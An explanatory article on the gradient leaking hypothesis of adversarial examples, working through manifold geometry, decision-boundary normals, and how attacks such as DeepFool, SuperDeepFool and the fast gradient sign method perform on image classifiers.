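# Gradient leaking: do adversarial perturbations exploit gradients that point away from the data?

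## What does the gradient leaking hypothesis claim?

The gradient leaking hypothesis is a proposed explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) attributes this weakness to the direction of the changes that most affect a trained network's output. Natural images lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible images, and these changes point almost straight off that surface. An attacker who follows them needs to move an image only a very short distance to change the network's answer.

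Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013 but have not eliminated them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that correctly labels 94.78% of the ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. One of the most robust networks they examined keeps an accuracy of about 71%. They also report that the field has no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Candidates include the near-linear behaviour of networks, their use of predictive patterns that people cannot see, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gradient leaking is another candidate and overlaps with several of these.

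### Classifiers, perturbations and gradients

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier assigns a class to every point in this space, including the overwhelming majority that look like television static.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and wrote the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, the problem is to find the shortest vector r that makes the classifier assign that label to x + r, with all pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1. The vector r is the adversarial perturbation, and its direction matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made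 the images barely readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made it misclassify all of them.

The meaning of "shortest" depends on how length is measured, and two measures are common. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.03 but an l2 norm of 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures. Angles are defined using the l2 norm, and most of what follows uses it too. Li and colleagues suggest, in the supplement to their paper, that their framework suits l2 attacks better.

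Many attacks use the input gradient to find their perturbation. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of a smoothly varying network output with respect to each pixel value. That output might be the probability of "cat", or the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value, so it is a direction in pixel space, the one in which the output rises fastest per unit of l2 distance. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights, which stay fixed here.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attack can compute the gradient of the loss only once, keep just the sign of each entry, and shift each pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction of its sign. A shift of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image,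 was enough to change how the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph.

The attacker has to cross the decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs that receive the same score for both. Requiring equal scores is one equation, which removes one dimension, so in a 3,072-dimensional space the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, usually curved. At each point on the boundary, exactly one line is perpendicular to it, and the direction of that line is the boundary normal. The gradient of the difference between the two scores lies along this normal, because the difference stays at zero in every direction within the boundary.

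### The data manifold

Almost every point in pixel space is noise. Much of machine learning relies on the manifold hypothesis, which says that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called the data manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has between 26 and 43 dimensions, although each picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 for a single class of CIFAR-10.

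The tangent space at a point x of the manifold consists of the velocities at x of all smooth curves that pass through x and stay on the manifold. These are the directions in which an image can change while remaining, to first order, a natural image. The normal space consists of all directions perpendicular to the tangent space. For a 20-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's pixel space, the tangent space has 20 dimensions and the normal space has 3,052. Any vector at x splits uniquely into a tangent part and a normal part, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the vector. A perturbation is on-manifold if it ends at another point of the manifold and off-manifold otherwise.

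The manifold is an idealisation. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that nothing formally guarantees the mathematical properties the word implies. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the number of dimensions differs between classes, so a union of manifolds describes images better than a single one. We can still speak of tangent and normal directions at an image, but distances along the manifold require more care.

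### The hypothesis

Li and colleagues state their hypothesis for two classes. Let h(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the first class, and let x be a point on the data manifold. Split the input gradient into its two parts:

∇h(x) = v∥ + v⊥

Here v∥ lies in the tangent space and v⊥ in the normal space. The hypothesis is that in typical trained classifiers

‖v∥‖ ≪ ‖v⊥‖

so the tangent part is much the shorter of the two. They set this against an ideal in which the gradient lies wholly in the tangent space. A tiny step off the manifold would then leave the prediction unchanged (to first order, that is, ignoring curvature), and an attacker would have to move the image towards other natural images. Every working classifier needs some tangent part, since h has to vary along the manifold in order to tell the classes apart. The normal part is the leak.

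With two classes, the gradients of the probability, the loss and the raw score from which the network computes both all lie along the same line. The probability and the loss each steadily rise or fall with that one score, so the gradients differ only in length and sign. With more classes, they can lie along different lines.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) had already made a related argument. It reasons that if the loss is constant on the manifold around x, as it nearly is when a network has learned its task well, then the loss has no slope in any tangent direction, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. The similar term "gradient leakage" has an unrelated meaning in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. There it refers to reconstructing private training data from the gradients that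 the devices send, as in *Hear No Evil* (2025).

The formal statement sets no threshold for "much shorter", which is a problem in high dimensions. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its squared length in any given 20-dimensional tangent space, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 85 degrees. A gradient unrelated to the data would therefore satisfy the inequality too. Near-perpendicularity is informative about a network only when compared with the value for a random direction, called the random baseline. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues trained does fall below this baseline, with 4.0% of its gradient's squared length in the 300 directions in which the images vary most, compared with 9.8% for a random direction.

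### Why accuracy leaves the gradient free

Li and colleagues argue that a network can have excellent test results and still have a gradient that points in the wrong direction, because training loss and test accuracy depend only on the values of h at data points, which lie on the manifold. If a function e is zero everywhere on the manifold and takes any values elsewhere, then h + e agrees with h on every training and test image, so it has the same loss and accuracy. Away from the manifold, where most adversarial examples lie, the two functions can differ by any amount, so one may be robust and the other very fragile.

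Suppose each image has two pixels and all the data lie on the horizontal axis, where the second pixel value x₂ is zero. The classifier's score is x₁, with positive scores going to one class and negative scores to the other. The decision boundary is then the vertical axis, and the gradient is (1, 0), which is tangent to the data. Now add e = 28.6 × x₂ to the score. Every data point keeps its old score because x₂ is zero for all of them, so no test on natural data could distinguish the two classifiers. But the gradient is now (1, 28.6), at an angle of 88 degrees to the data.

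*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for curved manifolds. Any smooth function on the data manifold can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen derivatives in the normal directions, provided the chosen derivatives form the gradient of some function. The paper is about explanations of decisions, not attacks. In its example, a bank's loan model takes an applicant's gender, income and tax, and tax is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient, which many explanation methods display, now consists almost entirely of income and tax, although gender has nine times the weight of income in the original model. The added term also makes the model brittle, because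 a tax entry that is off by 0.001 moves the score by 1, more than gender's whole contribution of 0.9.

The ambiguity argument shows that good accuracy doesn't rule out a leak, but it doesn't show that training produces one, since the data fit the harmless score x₁ as well as the leaky one. Showing that requires measurement and a cause. Li and colleagues propose that networks pick up small-scale features, which are directions in which the data vary little but which still predict the label.

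Real images lie near the manifold, not exactly on it, and the farther they scatter from it, the more they constrain e. If the data in the two-pixel example scatter by 0.01 above and below the axis, the added term shifts their scores by up to 0.29, which is too little to change the class of a point whose score is 3. With a scatter of 0.1, the shift reaches 2.86, and some points with smaller scores land in the wrong class.

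In the two-pixel example, the leaked part of the gradient does not help classify the data. Li and colleagues give a less artificial illustration, in which the data lie on a wavy surface and the label depends on whether a point is above or below a flat plane that cuts through the waves. A two-dimensional version puts the data on the curve x₂ = 0.1 × sin(x₁), with one class above the horizontal axis and the other below. The axis is a very simple boundary that separates the classes perfectly. Yet every data point is within 0.1 of it, while the distance along the curve from the crest of a wave to the other class is about 1.57. A robust classifier with the same labels exists, but its boundary is a series of vertical lines, one for each place where the curve crosses the axis, which is harder for a network to learn.

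### How the distance shrinks

We can calculate how much a leak reduces robustness. Let s be the network's score at x, positive for the correct class and zero on the boundary, and let g be its gradient. We assume the manifold and the boundary are both flat enough near x for the score to change at a steady rate.

An attacker who can move anywhere goes directly against the gradient. The score then falls by ‖g‖ per unit of distance and reaches zero after s/‖g‖. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold can use only the tangent part of the gradient. The score falls by ‖v∥‖ per unit (with v∥ now standing for the tangent part of g), and the trip takes s/‖v∥‖. Dividing one distance by the other leaves ‖v∥‖/‖g‖, which is the cosine of the angle θ between the gradient and the tangent space:

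shortest distance to an error = on-manifold distance × cos θ

Suppose the nearest error on the manifold is 3 units away and the gradient makes an angle of 88 degrees with the tangent space. The cosine of 88 degrees is 0.035, so the nearest error of any kind is about 0.10 away. The two-pixel classifier with the added term is an example. The shortest route from the data point (3, 0) to its boundary goes down by 0.105 and left by 0.004, so almost none of the movement is along the data. The distance shrinks proportionally faster as the angle approaches 90 degrees. It would be 1.5 at 60 degrees and 0.52 at 80 degrees, and going from 88 to 89 degrees would halve it.

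The result does not depend on the gradient's length. Multiplying the score by ten makes the gradient ten times as long but does not move the boundary. Li and colleagues therefore advise that a defence should address the gradient's direction, whereas many existing methods only shorten the gradient, which reduces the useful tangent part along with the leak.

The cosine relation is meant to hold only to an order of magnitude, and only where the manifold and the boundary are relatively flat. It fails at a crest of the wavy curve, for example, where the curve is horizontal and the gradient is vertical. The angle between them is 90 degrees, so the formula gives a distance of zero, while the true distance is 0.1. If each class sits on a separate manifold, there may be no path along the data from one class to the other. The "on-manifold distance" is then an extrapolation along the tangent space,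 not the length of a path through real images. Under the l-infinity norm, the best perturbation follows the signs of the gradient rather than the gradient itself, so the simple cosine relation no longer applies.

### Perpendicular to what?

Discussions of adversarial examples tend to run three statements together:

- The shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary.
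- The input gradient at a natural image is nearly perpendicular to the data manifold.
- The decision boundary runs nearly parallel to the data manifold.

The gradient leaking hypothesis is only the statement about the gradient and the manifold. The claim that the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle is a premise. It follows from the geometry of shortest paths, so it holds for both robust and fragile classifiers. Li and colleagues combine this premise with the hypothesis to conclude that the boundary is nearly parallel to the manifold, which they offer as the more intuitive description of a leak.

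*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives an example that shows how the statements differ. The data form a horizontal sheet of red and blue clusters halfway up a cube. A network trained on such data learned a decision boundary that is a second sheet, close to the data, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than the vertical wall between the clusters that one might expect. The shortest path across either boundary is perpendicular to it. With the wall, that path runs along the data towards points of the other colour, but with the sheet it goes straight up or down, away from all the data. Evidence that perturbations are perpendicular to the boundary therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot support the hypothesis by itself.

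"Nearly parallel" here describes the angle between the boundary and just one of the manifold's 20 independent tangent directions. A flat boundary, which has 3,071 dimensions, contains at least the other 19 for any network, because the score has only one direction of steepest change within the tangent space. That direction meets the boundary at a right angle in the ideal case, and at 2 degrees when the gradient is at 88 degrees to the manifold.

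The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee a near-parallel boundary, because the gradient at x describes the score only very close to x, and the boundary may be farther away. Suppose we add 0.5 × sin(60 × x₂) to the score x₁ in the two-pixel example. This term is also zero on the data, and it makes the gradient there (1, 30), again about 88 degrees from the data. But the term can change the score by at most 0.5, so the boundary stays at least 2.5 away from the point (3, 0), where the score is 3. The classifier is robust there even though its gradient leaks. Defences that rely on gradient masking have the reverse mismatch, where the gradient is uninformative but the boundary is still close. The conclusion holds only if the slope at the image persists as far as the boundary. It seems to in the ordinary networks that Li and colleagues tested, where the smallest perturbations they could find were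 spread over the data's main and minor directions in almost exactly the same proportions as the gradients.

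## Why is the shortest adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the decision boundary?

The shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary for a geometric reason that isn't specific to neural networks. If a sphere centred on an image x grows until it first touches the boundary, the radius that ends at the point of contact is the shortest perturbation. The sphere touches the boundary without crossing it, so the two surfaces share a tangent plane at that point, and the radius is perpendicular to that plane. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) specifies that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it lands, not at x.

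### The derivation

Let F be the score of the correct class minus the score of some other class, so F is positive at x and zero on the boundary between the two classes. We want the r with the smallest l2 length ‖r‖ that satisfies F(x + r) = 0. We can require F to be zero rather than negative because F is continuous. Any path from x to a point where F is negative must first cross the boundary, and from the nearest boundary point an arbitrarily small extra step normally causes the error. Minimising ½‖r‖² gives the same r and has a simpler derivative.

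The method of Lagrange multipliers handles problems of this kind. At the best point, the gradient of the quantity we are minimising has to be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, since otherwise we could slide along the boundary and make r shorter. The gradient of ½‖r‖² is r itself, and the gradient of the constraint is ∇F(x + r). Therefore

r = −λ∇F(x + r)

for some positive number λ. The gradient of F at a boundary point lies along the boundary normal, so r does too.

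This assumes that F has a non-zero gradient at the landing point. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks are piecewise linear (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*), so their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. If a crease juts out towards x, the nearest point can lie on the crease, and r then points between the normals of the adjoining pieces.

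A right angle also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation is shortest. If x is at the centre of an elliptical region, four straight lines from x meet the edge at right angles, but only the two along the short axis are shortest. Paiton and colleagues give the condition that where the boundary curves around x, its radius of curvature has to exceed its distance from x. The ends of the long axis fail this condition.

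### A flat boundary

For a linear classifier, F(x) = w · x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient is w everywhere, so r = −λw. Substituting this into F(x + r) = 0 gives λ = F(x)/‖w‖², and hence

r = −F(x)w/‖w‖²

The length of r is F(x)/‖w‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this step as the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary.

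If w = (3, 4) and F(x) = 10, then ‖w‖² = 25 and r = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The score falls by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, exactly enough to reach the boundary. Changing only the second coordinate would take a step of length 2.5, and changing only the first would take one of about 3.33.

A perturbation at an angle φ to the normal has to be 1/cos φ times as long as a perpendicular one to reach the boundary. A small error in direction therefore adds little length, only 1.5% for an error of 10 degrees. In 3,072 dimensions, however, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the normal is typically about 0.018, so a random step has to be about 55 times as long as the perpendicular one. This is why a network can withstand random noise that is much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

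*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) includes the limits on pixel values in its definition of the smallest perturbation, and these limits can rule out the perpendicular step. Suppose the second coordinate in the example can fall by at most 1. The first then has to fall by 2 to reach the boundary. The perturbation (−2, −1) has length 2.24 and is 27 degrees from the normal, but it is the shortest one allowed. The same can happen in an image with many pure black or white pixels.

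### How DeepFool follows a curved boundary

On a curved boundary, the equation r = −λ∇F(x + r) has r on both sides, so we can't simply read off the answer. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, repeats the linear step instead:

1. Compute F and its gradient at the current point.
2. Treat F as a linear function with that value and gradient, and move by −F∇F/‖∇F‖².
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

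These steps are a form of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeated linear approximation. They often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so the attack finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02.

Suppose DeepFool starts from (3, 1) and the decision boundary is F = 0, where F = x₁x₂ − 1. At the starting point, F is 2 and its gradient is (1, 3). The first step is (−0.2, −0.6), which leads to (2.8, 0.4) and lowers F to 0.12. The gradient there is (0.4, 2.8), and the second step leads to (2.794, 0.358), where F is only 0.0003. The total perturbation has length 0.674, while the nearest point of the boundary, (2.923, 0.342), is 0.662 away from the start. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore about 2% longer than the shortest one, and it meets the boundary at about 10 degrees from the normal.

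The procedure doesn't correct this error, because each step starts from the latest point and ignores the distance from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, prove that the method's steps converge to a point on the boundary under certain smoothness conditions, but note that the proof doesn't ensure that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there.

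Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has reached the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the normal at that point and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along that normal. If the projection brings the image back to its original class, the attack runs DeepFool again. In the example above, one projection shortens the perturbation from 0.674 to 0.663, almost the minimum. The gain can be much larger in a real network. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the median length was 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were also closer to perpendicular to the boundary.

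### The gradient at the image can point elsewhere

An attacker starts with the gradient at x, but the derivation concerns the gradient at x + r. The two gradients are the same if the score is linear. In the example with F = x₁x₂ − 1, their directions differ by 12 degrees.

The directions of the shortest perturbation and the gradient at the starting point can differ by far more. In the earlier two-pixel classifier with the score x₁ + 0.5 × sin(60 × x₂), the gradient at (3, 0) is 88 degrees from the data. The nearest point of the boundary is 2.5 to the left and only 0.03 down, so the shortest perturbation is within 1 degree of the data. It is perpendicular to the boundary, as the derivation requires, but it is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient at (3, 0).

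The angle between the gradient at an image x and the normal at the nearest boundary point shrinks as x gets closer to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a result that for any angle, however small, there is a distance from the boundary within which the two directions differ by less than that angle. The result does not specify this distance for a particular network, so we can't use it to determine whether real images are close enough for the difference to be small.

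Melamed and colleagues study wide two-layer networks with smooth units, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. They prove that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace hardly changes, relative to its size, over a perpendicular step that is short compared with the square root of the number of dimensions outside the subspace. In such a network, this part of the gradient at an image therefore persists over the distances that matter for adversarial examples.

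### More than two classes

A correctly classified CIFAR-10 image has nine decision boundaries, one for each wrong class. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the nearest one. For a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary is the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. Melamed and colleagues compare the gap to a distance the attack has to travel and the gradient difference to its speed.

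The runner-up class is therefore not always the closest. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10, class A has 8 and class B has 4. If the gradient difference has length 1 for A and 6 for B, then A's boundary is 2/1 = 2 away and B's is 6/6 = 1 away. DeepFool recalculates these ratios for every class at each step. Melamed and colleagues calculate them once, at the original image, to decide which classes to attack. They show two ImageNet photographs that defeated AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Their method succeeded by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

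This also affects the gradient of the loss, which many attacks follow. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, this gradient is the sum of the gradient differences for all the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability the network gives that class. In the example, A is about 55 times as probable as B, so A's term is about nine times as long as B's, even though B's boundary is closer. The loss gradient can therefore point in a different direction from the normal of the nearest boundary, even when every boundary is flat.

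A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, so it has to reach the region of that class. Its shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary of that region, which can't be closer than the nearest boundary overall and may face in a different direction.

### Other measures of length

The sphere argument depends on the l2 norm. Under the l-infinity norm, the points within a given distance of x form a cube, and a growing cube usually touches a flat boundary first at a corner. The direction from the cube's centre to a corner has entries of equal size, so only their signs depend on the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the sign step this way. Moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε × ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and no other step with the same l-infinity norm lowers it more.

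With w = (3, 4) and F(x) = 10, the attack needs ε = 10/7, or about 1.43, so the step is (−1.43, −1.43). Its largest change to either coordinate is smaller than that of (−1.2, −1.6), but its l2 length is slightly greater, and it points 8 degrees away from the normal.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) proves that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of w in the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of l-infinity is the sum of absolute values. The proof also covers perturbations confined to a subspace, where only the part of w inside the subspace affects the distance. For the l2 norm and the tangent space of the data manifold, the distance is s/‖v∥‖, the on-manifold distance from the previous section.

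How far the sign step strays from the normal depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. For a gradient g with D non-zero entries, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the cosine of the angle as

cos θ = ‖g‖₁/(√D × ‖g‖)

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is 1 when all the gradient's entries have the same absolute size, and it approaches 1/√D when one of the D entries dominates. For example, the gradient (0.5, 0.1) makes an angle of 33.7 degrees with its sign vector.

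If the entries of g are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). In high dimensions, ‖g‖₁ is then close to Dσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖ is close to σ√D. The cosine is therefore about √(2/π), or 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) derives this angle to explain why networks still work when their weights can take only two values. Anderson and Berg regard 37 degrees as very small in high dimensions, where two random vectors are almost perpendicular.

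To cross a flat boundary, a sign step at 37 degrees to the normal must be about 25% longer in l2 norm than the shortest perturbation that crosses it. The actual difference between attacks can be much larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which is about 25 times as large. Most of this difference is probably because the sign attack took a single step and used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

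### Why a right angle does not explain fragility

The derivation makes no assumption about the length of r, the training data or the data manifold. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), a point where F = 10 lies at distance 2 from the boundary, and a point where F = 0.1 lies at distance 0.02. The shortest perturbations from the two points have the same direction, perpendicular to the boundary, although one is a hundred times as long as the other.

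The derivation also applies to classifiers that resist adversarial perturbations, provided they are smooth at the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks can represent such functions. Paiton and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, but the shortest path to it still meets it at a right angle. If a classifier always agreed with people, the smallest change that turned a cat into a dog would also be perpendicular to the boundary, though large enough for people to see a dog.

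An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for the short distance to the decision boundary. Li and colleagues attribute that short distance to gradient leaking rather than to the perturbation being perpendicular to the boundary.

The angle between a perturbation and the boundary is still a useful test of the attack. If an l2 perturbation meets a smooth boundary at an angle other than 90 degrees, and no pixel has reached its limit, the attack has not found the shortest perturbation, because sliding the endpoint along the boundary can shorten it.

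## How close to perpendicular are the perturbations that attacks find?

Attacks often find perturbations that are far from perpendicular to the decision boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured this on three CIFAR-10 networks by taking the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the point where the attack stopped. The cosine is 1 if the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and typically about 0.018 for a random direction.

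| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, early design) | 0.89 (27° from the normal) | 0.92 (23°) |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 (82°) | 0.72 (44°) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.21 (78°) | 0.80 (37°) |

DeepFool's perturbations are close to perpendicular to the boundary on LeNet, but on the two deeper networks they run almost along the boundary where they land. This is probably because a deep network's gradient changes quickly from point to point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, relative to its own length, and found that it averaged 74 per unit of distance for an ordinarily trained network. SuperDeepFool's perturbations on the WideResNet have a median length of 0.09, and over that distance the gradient could change by up to 6.7 times its own length. DeepFool adds up steps that follow the gradient at several points, so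 the total may point in a different direction from the gradient at the last point.

SuperDeepFool's cosines are also below 1. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.80 would mean that a 20% shorter perturbation exists. But five other attacks on the same WideResNet found perturbations with median lengths of 0.10 to 0.13, all longer than SuperDeepFool's median of 0.09. Many of SuperDeepFool's perturbations may end at creases in the boundary, where even the shortest perturbation need not be perpendicular.

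### Angles along straight lines between images

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, estimated the normal from the shape of the boundary itself. They drew a straight line from a test image to either another test image or an adversarial example, and measured the angle at which the line crossed the boundary. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Halve the line repeatedly to locate the point where the label changes.
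2. Draw 5,000 random points around this crossing point, with a standard deviation of one millionth.
3. Attack each of these points until its label changes, and locate the boundary on the path from the original point to the attacked one.
4. Subtract the first crossing point from all 5,000 new ones, and find the direction in which the differences vary least.

The boundary is almost flat over such a tiny region, so the new crossing points spread out in every direction along it and hardly at all across it. The direction in which they vary least is therefore the normal to the boundary, which Bell and colleagues could compute to a precision of 0.003.

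The paper doesn't specify which images or which attack it used for this test. The images were probably the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels. ImageNet photographs have about 150,000 values each, so 5,000 differences would show no variation in most directions, and the normal couldn't be identified. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, also illustrates the method with a line from a 4 to a 6. In their other MNIST experiments, Bell and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that searches for a small l2 perturbation, and a repeated version of the sign step.

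Neither kind of line tended to cross the boundary at a right angle, although the lines to adversarial examples came closer. The paper plots the angles but gives no average. It is also slightly uncertain which kind came closer, because Bell's thesis repeats the result but then, in discussing the 4-to-6 example, describes shallow angles as especially typical of adversarial images. For comparison, a random line in 784 dimensions typically meets a flat boundary at only about 2 degrees, so a crossing at 30 degrees would be far from perpendicular but much closer to it than a random line would typically be.

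The theorem guarantees a right angle only for the shortest perturbation, so these angles don't contradict it. A line to another test image isn't aimed at the nearest point of the boundary. A line to an adversarial example may not be either, because repeated sign steps don't minimise the l2 norm and the limits on pixel values can rule out a perpendicular step. Paiton and colleagues found that most adversarial examples for MNIST lie in a thin region between the decision boundary and the limits on pixel values. Bell and colleagues did not check whether their perturbations were the shortest, so their result describes the perturbations that the attacks found, which may not be the shortest ones.

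They also found that the network's gradients were not perpendicular to the boundary, and attributed this to the number of classes. Suppose classes A and B tie at 0.34 each at one point on the boundary and at 0.40 each at another, and a third class has the remaining probability. A's probability rises along the boundary from the first point to the second, so its gradient must have a component along the boundary. Only the gradient of the difference between the two tied scores has to be perpendicular to the boundary.

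### One direction for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) shows that an attacker can change a network's labels for most images by adding the same perturbation to each one. The algorithm builds this perturbation by going through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the extra push that DeepFool finds for that image, then brings the total back within the size limit. One such perturbation changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. It changed the labels that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, gave to 93.3% of 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not seen.

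Their explanation is that the decision boundaries near different images face in similar directions. To test this, they computed a DeepFool perturbation for each of many images, scaled the perturbations to the same length, and used a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the perturbations they account for. Random vectors would be spread over a very large number of directions, but CaffeNet's perturbations were concentrated in far fewer.

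Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the top 100 directions, with a length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of a fresh set of images, while random vectors of the same length from the whole space changed 10%. A universal perturbation of that length changed 85%.

A simple calculation with flat boundaries gives a success rate of about 40%, close to the 38%. The paper's estimates imply that a typical image is about 50 units from the boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional space typically has a component of about 2,000/√100 = 200 units along any given normal in that space, which is enough to cross. But half of these vectors point away from the boundary, and some of the others have too small a component. In the whole space, the typical component is only about 5 units, so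 the 10% success rate presumably comes from images that are unusually close to a boundary.

The paper assumes that its DeepFool perturbations are normal to the boundary and does not measure their angles. DeepFool's cosine on ResNet-18 is 0.14, so the 100 directions may describe DeepFool's perturbations better than they describe the true normals. The 38% is a direct count of changed labels, so it does not depend on this assumption.

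A network can have more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the images. The cosine between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

### Many directions for one image

For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, which the search reached for all 100 of their CIFAR-10 test images.

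The table shows how many images out of 100 a ResNet-50 misclassified along the first and tenth directions. The numbers come from dividing the paper's accuracies by the network's accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Length (l2) | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
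| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the tenth direction is almost as dangerous as the first once the perturbation has a length of 0.25. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they found. The distance to the boundary generally grew smoothly and slowly as they included more directions. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sit on sharp spikes of the boundary. They could count only the mixtures that reached the boundary within the allowed pixel values. In the ordinary network, at least 40% of the mixtures did.

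An image therefore has no single adversarial direction, even if one perturbation is the shortest. If the first direction is normal to the boundary at its nearest point, the other 49 are parallel to the boundary's tangent plane at that point, because they are all perpendicular to the first. They also don't have to be normal to the boundary where they cross it. Each is the shortest only among the directions still available, so it only has to line up with the part of the normal that lies in those directions.

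A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary would never reach it. The other directions must therefore meet a curved part of the boundary, or the boundary of another wrong class. Other classes can account for only a few of them. If all nine boundaries around a CIFAR-10 image were flat, their normals would span at most nine dimensions, and an exact search would find nothing after the ninth direction. The actual search was approximate and had to stay within pixel limits, which could add some directions. Even so, curvature probably explains most of the 50 directions.

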